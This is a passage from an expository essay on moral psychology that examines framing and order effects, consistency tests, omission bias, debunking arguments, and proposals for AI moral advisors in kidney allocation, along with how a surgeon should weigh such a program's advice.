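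The same participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. Program A saves 200 of them, while program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Other participants read the same programs described by the number of deaths, with 600 people dying under A. On the first problem they read, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording described people saved, and 79% did when it described deaths. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 43% and 83%.

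If the two descriptions mean the same thing, anyone whose choice depends on the wording has made conflicting judgments. The psychologist David Mandel denies that they mean the same thing. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, it is sensible to choose the safe program in the first version and the gamble in the second.

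Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem people read, but choices on that problem were closer to even. This isn't decisive, because a participant who has just seen a similar problem worded the other way may realize that the numbers are exact. Their stronger reply is that experts on framing effects know the numbers are meant to be exact, yet the effect was no smaller among philosophers who claimed that expertise.

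### Whether any single ranking fits the choices

Experiments on order and wording need a feature that everyone agrees is irrelevant. Researchers can avoid this requirement by checking a person's choices against each other. Suppose someone says which of two outcomes of a war would be more right, and does this three times. (The numbers are invented, in millions of people.)

| | Outcome chosen | Outcome rejected |
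|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | X: 3 civilians spared, 1 soldier saved | Y: 2 civilians, 3 soldiers |
| Choice 2 | Y: 2 civilians, 3 soldiers | Z: 1 civilian, 5 soldiers |
| Choice 3 | Z: 1 civilian, 5 soldiers | 3 civilians, 2 soldiers |

The first two choices imply that X is at least as right as Y, and Y at least as right as Z. In the third, she prefers Z to an outcome that is better than X, because that outcome spares as many civilians as X and saves a million more soldiers. So Z must be more right than X, which contradicts the first two choices, although any two of the three could come from a consistent ranking.

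The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids this. If a chain of choices implies that one outcome is at least as right as another, no choice may imply that the second is more right than the first. The axiom allows ties, so if the rejected outcome in choice 3 had been X itself, she could say that X, Y and Z are equally right and that she picked among them arbitrarily.

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) applied this test to 1,745 American adults. Participants read about a war that country A is certain to win. If A bombs civilians in country B, the war ends sooner and fewer soldiers die. In one example, 6 million soldiers die if A fights conventionally, and almost none die if it kills 4 million civilians. A can also choose options in between, which save about six soldiers for every four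 civilians killed. Participants chose the option they felt was morally right.

Each participant answered 21 versions that differed in how many soldiers were at risk and how many soldiers each civilian death would save, then answered all 21 again with one fact changed. In the baseline, the civilians opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other set, either the civilians supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Most participants (71%) compromised at least once, choosing to kill some civilians to save some soldiers.

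A participant could violate GARP up to 152 times in 21 answers. Guzmán and colleagues compared the baseline answers with simulated ones.

| | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: consistent except for one random slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated: each answer copied from a random participant | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
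| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |

The fourth row is the most informative comparison. Its simulated participants respond to the number of lives at stake as real participants do on average, but each one mixes the answers of many people, which produces dozens of contradictions.

The participants' average answers fit a formula for how right an outcome is. With one of its settings rounded to 2, it is

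v = √(α × c) + √((1 − α) × s)

where c is the number of civilians spared, s the number of soldiers saved, and α the weight on civilians. The square roots mean that each further life in a group adds a little less, which favors compromises. In the baseline α was 0.61. If each civilian death saves 1.5 soldiers, v is highest when A saves about 49% of the soldiers. If each civilian death saves three, the best share rises to 66%.

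The weight on civilians was 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and 0.49 when the civilians supported the war. If killing one civilian saves 1.5 soldiers, the best share of soldiers to save under these weights is about 27% in the first case and 61% in the second. Guzmán and colleagues count this change as coherent because most people would say that willingness to take part in a war matters. Only 31% of participants ever changed their choices in the opposite direction, for instance by killing more civilians when the soldiers had volunteered than when they were conscripts.

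Guzmán and colleagues conclude that an unconscious mental system weighs the values and finds the best available outcome. They argue that conscious reasoning could not have produced such consistent compromises, because a person would have to remember and check up to 435 comparisons. But someone who deliberately spared half the civilians and saved half the soldiers every time would also never violate GARP, apart from effects of rounding, and would not need to remember any comparisons. Satisfying GARP therefore doesn't show which procedure a person used, although this particular rule doesn't fit the average participant, who saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

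The results also bear on psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, in which quick emotional responses produce verdicts such as "don't push the man" and slower reasoning produces verdicts that favor saving the most lives. Greene had suggested that the emotion works like an alarm that cannot be weighed against anything, which would leave no room for compromise. He later wrote that his theory doesn't rule out compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answer that no version of the theory explains why people's compromises are so consistent.

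Violating GARP is an error by the standard that a person's judgments should not conflict with each other. This standard is weak, because a participant who gives civilians no weight and always bombs them never violates GARP.

Some violations may not be errors either. The woman in the example may think that civilians' and soldiers' lives can't be compared on one scale, so that the outcomes in choice 3 are not equal but neither is better. An extra million soldiers on one side wouldn't change that. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* discusses "taboo trade-offs" of this kind in product design, where a benefit to the environment may not make up for harm to people's health. If she picks only because she has to, her choices don't express a ranking, so she hasn't contradicted herself. Researchers could test this defense by offering her a coin flip, as in the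 kidney study by McElfresh and colleagues, and it fails if she would rather not flip.

### Rules of thumb outside their proper place

A perfectly consistent person may still follow a rule when the reason for it doesn't apply. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Moral Heuristics* (2005) that this is common. In his view, people rely on moral rules of thumb that usually work well, come to treat them as principles in their own right, and then apply them where they do harm. For example, people tend to condemn a company that knowingly accepts a few deaths because it has calculated that a safety measure isn't worth its cost. The rule against knowingly causing death is excellent, but almost every car maker and road builder accepts some risk of death.

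The best-known candidate for such a mistake is omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* (2012), the same participants judged how wrong various offenses were as acts and as omissions. Injuring someone scored an average of 20.0 as an act and 11.8 as an omission, cheating 9.8 and 6.2, and littering 12.1 and 9.8. Marijuana use also scored higher as an act, but that difference could have been due to chance.

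These ratings show that people draw the distinction, but not that they are wrong to do so. The psychologist Jonathan Baron has argued that the distinction is often a mistake, because he judges decisions by their consequences, which are the same in both cases. His argument relies on a moral theory that many people reject.

They have some good reasons to reject it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention the difference between snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer him your own. The philosopher Warren Quinn defended distinctions of this kind by arguing that people have a special claim to what is theirs, above all their own bodies and lives. If others could harm a person whenever it did slightly more good than leaving him alone, his life would hardly be his own. Another reason is practical. As *The psychology of experimental psychologists* points out, punishing people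 for harmful omissions would seem to create unlimited obligations, since each of us is always failing to prevent countless harms.

Neither reason covers every case. In an experiment that Baron and Ilana Ritov published in 1990, participants imagined that a flu would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and that a vaccine against it could kill a few. Many would accept the vaccine only if its risk was well below that of the flu. The child who bears the vaccine's risk also gets its benefit, so no child is put at risk for the sake of another. Parents who want their child to survive should prefer the smaller risk. Refusing a vaccine that is safer than the flu conflicts with that aim, so it is much better evidence of a misplaced rule than the ratings of injury and cheating.

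People may also use the distinction mainly to judge others. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* found no difference between active and passive generosity in participants' own choices. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people dividing money took a selfish default option more often when someone could punish them. They seem to have expected less blame for leaving things as they were, which would mean they understood the rule well enough to exploit it.

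People can also be insensitive to the number of lives at stake. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and others asked people to rate programs that would each save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp by providing clean water. Participants rated a program as more valuable if the camp held 11,000 people than if it held 250,000. They were apparently responding to the proportion saved, though a refugee's life isn't worth less in a larger camp. Few participants would defend this difference if it were pointed out to them, so it looks like an error by their own standards.

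The best defense of the participants is that a proportion can be informative. Saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 might keep a whole community going, and a program that reaches two-fifths of a camp may look better run than one that reaches a fiftieth. But the researchers fixed the number of lives saved, so at least the second reason should not have affected the participants' judgments. If it did, they were using a sensible rule for guessing how effective a program is, even though they already knew how many lives it would save.

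### Arguing from the cause of a judgment

In each of these cases, finding out what moved a judgment seems to weaken it. Philosophers call arguments of this kind debunking arguments. In general form:

1. Factor F causes people to make judgment J.
2. F is morally irrelevant.
3. So J lacks support.

The conclusion does not imply that J is false, since someone else may have good reasons for J unrelated to F.

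Peter Singer and Greene use this argument against the common verdict that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to save five people. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer proposes that humans evolved to recoil from violence at close quarters because for most of our history there was no other kind. Nobody could kill by throwing a switch, so we didn't evolve a similar response to doing so. Singer argues that how long a method of killing has existed makes no moral difference, so the response is no reason to think that pushing is worse than throwing a switch.

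Greene's version of the argument, in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), relies on his dual-process theory. He argues that personal violence triggers an emotional alarm and that philosophers then invent principles to justify the resulting judgment. If the alarm responds to something morally irrelevant, such as physical contact, the judgment and the principles both lose their support. Singer and Greene both conclude that we should give more weight to saving the most lives.

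The first premise is open to doubt. *On the Wrong Track* (2012) separates two claims in Greene's theory, that automatic processes produce verdicts like "don't push" and that controlled reasoning produces verdicts that save the most lives. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the other, since all moral judgments could be automatic. Greene's preferred verdicts would then have the same kind of source as the ones he debunks, which would undermine the contrast he draws. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) criticizes the theory as a whole.

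Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, challenges the second premise. He argues that Singer and Greene face a dilemma. If they rely on the fact that the verdict comes from emotion or evolution, their conclusion doesn't follow, because parents' concern for their children is also emotional and evolved, and it isn't a mistake. If they rely instead on the claim that physical closeness is irrelevant, they are making a moral claim that no brain scan could establish. Accepting that claim also makes the brain scans unnecessary, because closeness then gives no reason to treat the push as worse, whatever happens in people's brains.

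Greene began his reply to Berker in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010), which he labeled a work in progress, and developed his position in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014). He accepts that the argument needs a moral premise, but points out that the premise can be one everybody already holds. For instance, everyone agrees that a defendant's race shouldn't affect his sentence. If research shows that race does affect what juries decide, we learn from the research that some sentences are unjustified.

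Greene is right about race. For the trolley cases, his reply depends on people agreeing that closeness is irrelevant, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up provides some evidence about whether they do. On average, participants rated Push worse (5.3) than Drop (4.5) and Switch (3.7). Push and Drop both use a person's body to stop the boxcar, so the 0.8-point difference between them probably reflects the physical push. Yet when Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether it is worse to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way, no more than 14% of either group said it was. Those 14% could hardly have produced the difference by themselves, since each would have had to rate Push almost six points worse than Drop on a scale that spans only six points.

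So most of these participants seem to have responded to a feature that they reject. They already accept the second premise and don't need to adopt Singer's moral theory. But the argument discredits only the difference between their judgments of Push and Drop, which they could remove by judging Push more leniently, as Greene would like, or Drop more harshly.

It also leaves the other 0.8 points, the difference between Drop and Switch. The obvious explanation is that Drop uses someone as a means, whereas in Switch the death is a side effect. About 60% of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which says that this distinction matters. They would reject the premise that it is irrelevant, and an experiment showing that they respond to it would only confirm that they judge as they say they should. Berker's objection succeeds here, so Greene has to argue against the doctrine itself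 to debunk this part of the verdict.

### Errors that may be good shortcuts

Greene also has an argument that doesn't depend on calling any particular feature irrelevant. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are fast and work well for ordinary pictures but not for unusual ones. He argues that we should likewise trust our quick moral responses to familiar problems, because biology, culture or our own experience has had time to shape those responses, and think harder about new problems.

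The comparison suggests judging the patterns in this section less harshly. People don't have time to work out every consequence of an act, so a rule that occasionally goes wrong may be the best they can do. *Resource-rational contractualism* takes this view of moral rules of thumb, which it treats as approximations of an imagined bargain.

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, offer a general mathematical version. They represent a moral problem as a network, with a node for each person or group that matters and a link wherever one directly affects another. Three definitions follow:

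- *Breadth* is the number of nodes plus the number of links in the network a person has in mind. Someone who lumps several people together has a narrower picture, and must treat all of them alike.
- *Depth* is the number of steps ahead that the person works out the consequences.
- *Regret* is the total value of the best possible course of action minus the total value of the one the person chooses.

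Greater breadth makes each step of the calculation take more effort. In the simplest version of their model, someone with a fixed amount of effort who doubles the breadth must cut the depth at least in half. So a person has to choose between considering many people shallowly and considering a few people deeply.

Their worked example is a website with two extremists, two moderates, and one user who connects the two pairs. The site can sanction only the extremists or sanction the connector as well. A sanction immediately makes a user less extreme but causes resentment, which spreads along the links. The numbers are the total value of each policy, which is always negative because the model counts polarization and disagreement as losses.

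| Steps considered | Extremists only | Extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A site that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector too, because it misses the resentment that follows. Its regret is about 0.32, the difference between the two numbers in the bottom row. A site that looks far ahead but groups the connector with the extremists has the same regret. It predicts the resentment but can't sanction the extremists without also sanctioning the connector.

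In this framework, a rule of thumb is a good shortcut if its regret, averaged over the cases a person is likely to meet, is lower than that of any other method they have the time and mental capacity to use. Suppose that in 1,000 hypothetical cases, a rule against harming one patient to help others gives the wrong answer in 10, while a busy doctor who tries to calculate the consequences gets 40 wrong. If all the mistakes are equally bad, the doctor should follow the rule. But the rule's 10 wrong answers are still wrong, and showing that the rule is worth having doesn't excuse them, especially when someone has time to notice that the case is unusual.

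Regret also presupposes a fixed moral objective, as Kanwal and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, the site's goal is to minimize polarization and disagreement, with each step counting for 10% less than the one before. If the site cared only about the immediate effect, sanctioning the connector would be the right policy, and its regret would be zero. More computing power can't determine how much the future should count. Kanwal and colleagues face the same problem when they describe moral theories as shortcuts toward a shared objective. They treat duties as constraints that save effort by ruling out some options in advance. Someone who believes in those duties would reply that it is wrong to push the man even if the calculation took no effort.

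On the shortcut view, if people who share an objective make an error to save time, the error should shrink when they have more time. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up, participants who had to stop and reflect spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 seconds for the others, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. Perhaps 98 seconds wasn't enough, or perhaps they lacked something other than time, such as a way to tell how the case would have looked if they had read it first.

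## Predicting what people would judge if better informed and less biased

If people's judgments still depend on the order in which they read two cases, even after longer reflection, they may need outside help. A researcher who knows how far some factor moves a person's judgments can estimate what the person would have judged without it. A corrected judgment is a prediction of what someone would judge if they were informed, attentive and free of influences they reject. Replacing a clinician with a formula, as Goldberg did, removes only lapses, while correction aims to remove consistent mistakes too.

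### Artificial Improved Democracy

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call their plan for predicting these judgments Artificial Improved Democracy. It is a compromise between two older ways of putting morality into a computer. One is to program in principles, such as Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being, but somebody has to choose the principles, and moral philosophers don't agree on them. The other is to let the computer find patterns in thousands of verdicts on problems that people describe in their own words. This method avoids the need to choose a theory, but it requires a huge amount of data, and the computer can't give reasons that a patient who missed out on a kidney would recognize as reasons.

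The compromise takes the features from people and leaves the weights to the computer. It has seven steps:

1. Ask members of the public, or experts, to describe moral problems in some area.
2. Ask them which features matter morally. (For kidneys, the researchers also ask which features should not count.)
3. Edit the answers by clearing up vague ones, merging duplicates and adding features that ethicists have proposed but participants forgot.
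4. Construct cases in which the features conflict.
5. Ask people to judge those cases.
6. Fit a model to each person's judgments.
7. Try each model on new cases and improve it.

The researchers then improve each model by correcting it for ignorance, confusion and bias. The plan is democratic in that it starts from the opinions of the public, who pay for public hospitals and may not share the values of a hospital's ethics committee.

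In 2021 the kidney project had preliminary results for the second step. Almost all participants accepted urgency of need, time on the waiting list and the likelihood of a successful transplant as reasons. The vast majority rejected sexual orientation, political beliefs and reliance on government assistance, among other features. Participants were divided over mental health, criminal record and number of dependents. The team had also begun to use a website to collect choices between patients. The correction was still a proposal, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they had not tested all of their suggestions for it.

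Later kidney studies carried out more of the plan. Boerstler and colleagues, for example, fitted models to individual participants, and *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* examined how well such models match people's reasoning. These studies compared models with what people chose or said. To test a correction, a study would need to compare the corrected model with what the same people choose once they are better informed or less biased.

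### The ideal observer

The plan draws on an older philosophical theory, whose best-known defense is Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1951). A summary by the Swiss university EPFL lists six characteristics of Firth's ideal observer. He knows every nonmoral fact. He is "omnipercipient", which roughly means that he can vividly imagine everything at stake for everyone. He is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and in other respects normal. His knowledge covers only nonmoral facts because it would be circular to define right and wrong using an observer who already knew right from wrong.

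Some philosophers hold that an act is wrong because a well-informed, unbiased observer would disapprove of it. Kawall contrasts this with the view that the observer is merely good at detecting wrongness that is already there, as a thermometer detects a fever. On the first view, the observer can't be mistaken, because his disapproval makes the act wrong, just as a diving judge's scores settle who won.

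Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hold, roughly, that we are justified in believing an act to be wrong if and only if informed, rational and impartial observers would disapprove of it and of other acts of the same kind. So they need the program's output only as evidence of what such observers would judge. That judgment is in turn evidence of what is right, though either inference can fail.

The program's target is the judgment a particular person would make with some identifiable mistakes removed. This is easier to predict than the judgment of Firth's ideal observer, who knows far more than any human could and whom nobody can consult. Two people's judgments may still differ after such corrections.

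### Informed opinion on the death penalty

US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall made a prediction of this kind in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972). He argued that Americans knew almost nothing about capital punishment and that if they were fully informed they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". By the time he had to defend this claim in *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976), 35 states had passed new death penalty laws. The laws did not refute him, because his claim was about what people would think if they knew more.

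Researchers can test such a claim by informing people and asking them again. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write that *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment* (Vidmar and Sarat, 1976) confirmed the Marshall hypothesis. *Executing the Innocent* (Clarke, Lambert and Whitt, 2001) reviews the same study and several later ones and calls the results inconclusive, which fits the details better.

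In an experiment that took about an hour, Vidmar and Sarat gave each of 181 residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, one of four essays. One was a case against the idea that executions deter crime, another covered problems such as racial discrimination and botched executions, a third combined the two, and the fourth was not about the death penalty. Support for the death penalty fell substantially among people who read about it, but most of them did not end up opposed.

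A Canadian study in 1981 used a longer essay, library readings and group discussion. Support for the death penalty fell from about half of the students to 24%, and 71% opposed it afterwards. Marshall predicted this result, but the study had only 39 participants. A larger American study followed 190 students through a course that met for two hours every weekday for four weeks. Support fell a little, but most still favored the death penalty at the end.

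Studies published since that review have had mixed results. Lee, Bohm and Pazzani (2014), in *Knowledge And Death Penalty Opinion*, compared a death penalty class with another criminal justice class and found no evidence that knowledge reduces support for the death penalty. Harmon, Falco and Taylor (2022), in *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition*, surveyed 122 students before and after a semester-long course and found that greater knowledge was associated with greater opposition.

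Marshall expected that information would not change the minds of people who support execution because they think murderers deserve it. They can learn that executions don't deter crime and still consistently support them, because deterrence was never their reason. Clarke and colleagues reply that even this view depends on whether the people executed are guilty. In their small pilot study, reading about executions of innocent people made most participants somewhat less supportive of execution, though few changed dramatically. Lee and colleagues found that supporters who cared little about retribution didn't change their minds either, so a belief in retribution can't fully explain why people keep supporting execution.

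The result also depends on who selects the facts. Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery (2010), in *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis*, gave students information that either supported or opposed the death penalty, but not both. Students who initially opposed it became less opposed, while supporters did not change significantly. If one-sided information can weaken opposition, a fall in support after people read essays critical of the death penalty doesn't show what they would think if they knew everything relevant.

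The effect may not last. Bohm and Vogel, in *More than ten years after*, followed students who had taken a death penalty class. Their support for the death penalty had fallen by the end of the class, but two to three years later it had returned to its original level. They may have forgotten the facts, in which case their later opinion was again uninformed. Or they may have remembered the facts but no longer been influenced by the classroom, in which case their later opinion would be the better guide to their values. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing what the students still knew.

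Researchers can still correct for ignorance, but they have to measure the effect of information separately for each topic. If a participant in the kidney task changes his choice after learning more, and he regards the new information as relevant, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count the informed choice as better by his own standards. To test the correction, researchers could estimate it from one group of participants, use it to predict how a second group will choose once informed, and then inform the second group and compare its choices with the prediction.

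### Removing a rejected feature

Bias is easier to correct, at least on paper. The participant with the invented weights chose patient A with a probability of 0.525, because the terms for life years, dependents and drinks added up to 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.4 = +0.1. Suppose she says that drinking should not influence who gets a kidney. Setting its weight to zero leaves 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^0.3) = 0.426

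The predicted choice flips from A to B. The correction assumes that her other weights would stay the same if she stopped counting drinks. A researcher could check this by giving her new pairs that don't mention drinking. Both probabilities are close to one half, so she was nearly indifferent before the correction.

It might seem simpler never to give the computer any data on drinking. But suppose the data come from real patients, and each extra year of life that a patient stands to gain goes with 0.4 fewer drinks a day, as it does for A and B. A model without data on drinking will then credit life years with part of the effect of drinking. Their weight will rise from 0.1 to about 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.18. For the same pair,

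0.18 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = +0.1

and the probability of choosing A is 0.525 again. Deleting the feature has changed nothing for this pair, except that drinking no longer appears in the model. Researchers should therefore fit the model with the feature included and set its weight to zero afterwards.

Another option is to hide the feature from the people making the judgments. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg compare this to Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Participants who don't know a patient's race can't respond to it directly, but they may still respond to a feature such as a postal code, which is correlated with both race and wealth.

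To find out whether a model uses a feature such as postal code as a stand-in for race, researchers need to know the patients' race, even though the model shouldn't use race to recommend a patient. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest comparing how likely a black patient and a white patient are to get the kidney when their other features are equal. Researchers have to match the patients on the features the person accepts and let the postal code vary. If they also match the patients on postal code, a model that uses it as a stand-in for race will treat both patients the same, and the comparison will show no bias.

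Some acceptable features are unequally distributed, such as waiting time, because better doctors get their patients onto the list sooner. A person who rejects wealth as a reason may still want waiting time to count in full, or may want to adjust it for patients who were diagnosed late. Setting the weight of wealth to zero doesn't show which they want, so someone has to ask them.

### What disagreement should do to the surgeon's confidence

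Suppose researchers have corrected the surgeon's model and he can consult it at 3 a.m. Woken at that hour, he picks the patient his corrected judgment would favor 85% of the time. The program picks that patient 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of his. (These figures are invented.)

Out of 100 such nights, both are right on 68 (0.85 × 0.80 × 100) and both are wrong on 3. They agree on 71 nights, and he is right on 68 of them, or 96%. They disagree on the other 29, and he is right on 17 of those, or 59%.

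So when the program disagrees with the surgeon, the surgeon is still more likely to be right, and if he had to act at once, he should keep his own choice. With two patients to choose between and independent errors, whichever of the surgeon and the program is more accurate overall is also more likely to be right when they disagree. If exhaustion had cut the surgeon's accuracy to 70%, he would be right in only 37% of disagreements, and with no time to think he should take the program's choice.

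He does have a few minutes, and the program helps him decide when to use them. Twelve of his 15 mistakes fall on the 29 nights when its prediction differs from his choice. If he reconsidered on those nights and was right nine times in ten, he would be right on about 94 nights in total instead of 85. He will reconsider better if the program displays the features behind its prediction. He may find that B has waited much longer, which he had forgotten, or that the features don't include his reason for choosing A.

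The program's errors may well not be independent of the surgeon's, because it learned from his choices. His grogginess doesn't affect the program, but any prejudice that affected his choices at his desk does, unless the correction removed it. A false entry in the chart may also mislead both. In the table, his accuracy stays at 85% and the program's at 80%, but how often they are wrong together varies.

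| Out of 100 nights | Independent errors | Some shared errors | All his errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 75 | 80 |
| Only the surgeon right | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| Only the program right | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Chance he is right if they agree | 96% | 88% | 84% |
| Chance he is right if they disagree | 59% | 67% | 100% |

In the last column, the program disagrees with the surgeon only when he is right, so it never catches a mistake, and its agreement should make him very slightly less confident than the 85% he started with. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that the surgeon is justified in being more confident if the program agrees with him than if it disagrees. That is true in the first two columns but not in the last. A program that imitates the surgeon could be highly accurate and still be useless as a check on his prejudices.

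A disagreement also means little if the surgeon has no real preference between the two patients. Ideally, a program would predict this too, but that is hard. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared language models with people on kidney choices that allowed indecision. Further training on human answers brought the models closer to people and made them express indecision more often, but they were still poor at identifying when indecision was appropriate.

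### More than one way to idealize a person

The calculation assumes that the surgeon has a single corrected judgment to predict. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, doubt that people have such a judgment. They are criticizing a related proposal by the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu for a program that would advise users according to principles the users declare in advance. Liu and colleagues object that people are never free of bias, so there is no moment when they could enter their true values. In their view, people put their preferences together as the situation requires, and they consider this flexibility useful because it lets people respond to new situations.

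This objection applies less to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's plan because they infer weights from hundreds of choices rather than from one declaration. But they still have to define "informed". The surgeon might learn more about his patients by studying survival statistics or by spending an hour with each of them. Either would make him better informed, but he might choose different patients depending on which he did.

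Order effects raise the same problem. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest predicting what people would judge if they had seen a case framed in more than one way. But in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's trolley experiment, the order of the cases still affected people's judgments after they had read both, so there can be two different answers to what a person would judge after seeing both.

The objection shows only that some choices, not all, lack a corrected judgment. People answer easy pairs too consistently to be making up their preferences each time. If every sensible way of informing the surgeon leads him to choose patient B, the program can simulate any of those ways. If different ways lead him to choose different patients, the program should report that the results differ instead of naming a patient. This is most likely to happen with close calls, where he most wants help.

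A corrected model can also go out of date. Liu and colleagues give the example of people whose values changed after they watched the video of George Floyd's murder. A model fitted before such a change would steer its user back toward views they no longer hold.

### Confusion and sensitivity to context

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would look for confusion by varying how much information people have to consider. A participant might see pairs of patients described by three features, then six, then nine. Suppose the weight she gives to dependents falls from 0.4 with three features to 0.1 with nine. If she lost track of the dependents among the other facts, her corrected judgment should use 0.4. But one of the added facts, such as a patient's conviction for child abuse, may have given her a reason to count dependents less, in which case restoring the 0.4 would introduce an error.

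Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that the two are hard to tell apart. Researchers could add only facts that she considers irrelevant, such as the patients' hair color. These give her no reason to change the weight, so if it still falls, the cause is probably the extra load. They could also give her more time, or let her hide the facts she has finished with, and see whether the weight recovers. Repeating the pairs would help too, since a confused person will often answer inconsistently, while someone applying a principle about child abuse should apply it each time. That last test isn't conclusive, because a confused person who always copes with overload by looking only at the first two lines will also answer consistently.

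### Features people reject by mistake

The correction for bias relies on people's own statements about what shouldn't count, and those statements can be wrong. Liu and colleagues point out that people pay attention to causation, intention and the size of the harm when they blame someone, but care more about the motive when they praise someone. People generally believe that they use the same standards for both, or that they should. Liu and colleagues argue that the difference is no failing, because blame serves to punish and praise serves to build relationships. If they are right, a user who asked a program to make her praise and blame by the same standards would be asking it to correct something that wasn't an error.

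The participant who rejects drinking as a reason may be in a similar position. Like some of the people interviewed about kidney choices, she may have assumed that a heavy drinker would take poor care of the new kidney and so gain fewer years than the description stated. If so, part of the weight she gave to drinking was legitimate by her own standards, because she accepts life years as a reason, and removing all of it would overcorrect.

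She could settle this herself if someone showed her the pattern. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, describe a program that would find the principles behind a user's judgments, point out conflicts between them, and leave her to decide which to endorse. She might make up a respectable reason for a prejudice she would rather keep. Still, a program that displays both figures, 0.525 with drinking and 0.426 without it, at least shows her that the choice of patient depends on her answer.

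### Relying on the program

Some critics fear that people who consult such programs will lose the ability to make moral judgments themselves. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that the danger is exaggerated, that designers can reduce it, and that the benefit of fewer moral mistakes outweighs it. They compare the program to GPS, which drivers sensibly trust over their own instincts.

The comparison also supports the critics. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, cite research indicating that habitual use of GPS weakens people's sense of direction. They argue that this loss is acceptable for drivers because map reading is only a means to an end, but that moral skill is valuable in itself, and getting better at something else doesn't make up for losing it. The surgeon also has a more practical reason to worry, because on a night when the program is down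 he will have to choose alone and may be out of practice.

How much skill the surgeon loses probably depends on how he uses the program. Landes and colleagues distinguish between deferring to someone and learning from them by inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she has to take his word for it, but if he points at the window, she can see for herself. A surgeon who reads the program's choice before making his own, and then follows it, is deferring. If he chooses first and the program then points to a feature he may have overlooked, he still has to judge for himself. Choosing first also keeps his errors closer to independent of the program's, which the calculation above requires.

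He may also ignore the program whenever it disagrees with him. Liu and colleagues expect this, because people tend to accept information that fits their views and attack information that doesn't. With independent errors, a surgeon who never acted on a disagreement would still be right on 85 nights in 100, and would gain only extra confidence on the 71 nights when the program agreed. A program that learned from which predictions he accepted would be worse, because it would gradually come to repeat his prejudices, and their combined results would become those in the last column of the table.

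O'Neill and colleagues distinguish help given on the spot from help given in advance. One form of help on the spot is a program that warns users when they are short of sleep. A surgeon woken at 3 a.m. would have little use for that warning, but help in advance might suit him better. If he learned at his desk that patients' drinking affected his choices more than he thought it should, he could decide whether to change how he chooses, with time to think and colleagues to ask. He would still know this when the phone rang, even without the program to hand.

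## Differences between individuals and groups, and the problem of averaging them

A program fitted to one surgeon's choices needs to represent only his views. A hospital that wants a single policy for allocating kidneys has to consult many people, and they will disagree. Some of their disagreements would disappear if everyone reconsidered or had the same facts, but others would remain however long they talked. It helps to know which kind each disagreement is before combining their views.

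### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose two members of a hospital committee see the same pair of patients. One picks A, who would gain more life years, and the other picks B, who has more dependents. At least four things could explain the disagreement.

| Source | What it would mean here | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Either member might have chosen differently on another day | Each member's answers to the same pair on several occasions |
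| Factual beliefs | One member doubts that A will look after the kidney | New answers after both have the same facts |
| Weights | Both count life years and dependents, but at different rates of exchange | Each member's answers to many pairs in which the two features conflict |
| Procedures | One adds up points, as Omar did, while the other compares life years first, as Ruth did | Pairs on which the two procedures give different verdicts, response times, and remarks made while choosing |

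It makes sense to test for noise first, because researchers can't tell whether two members differ from each other more than each varies from week to week until they know how often each member reverses their own choices. Factual beliefs should come next, because a fitted model will make someone who expects A to neglect the kidney look like someone who cares little about life years.

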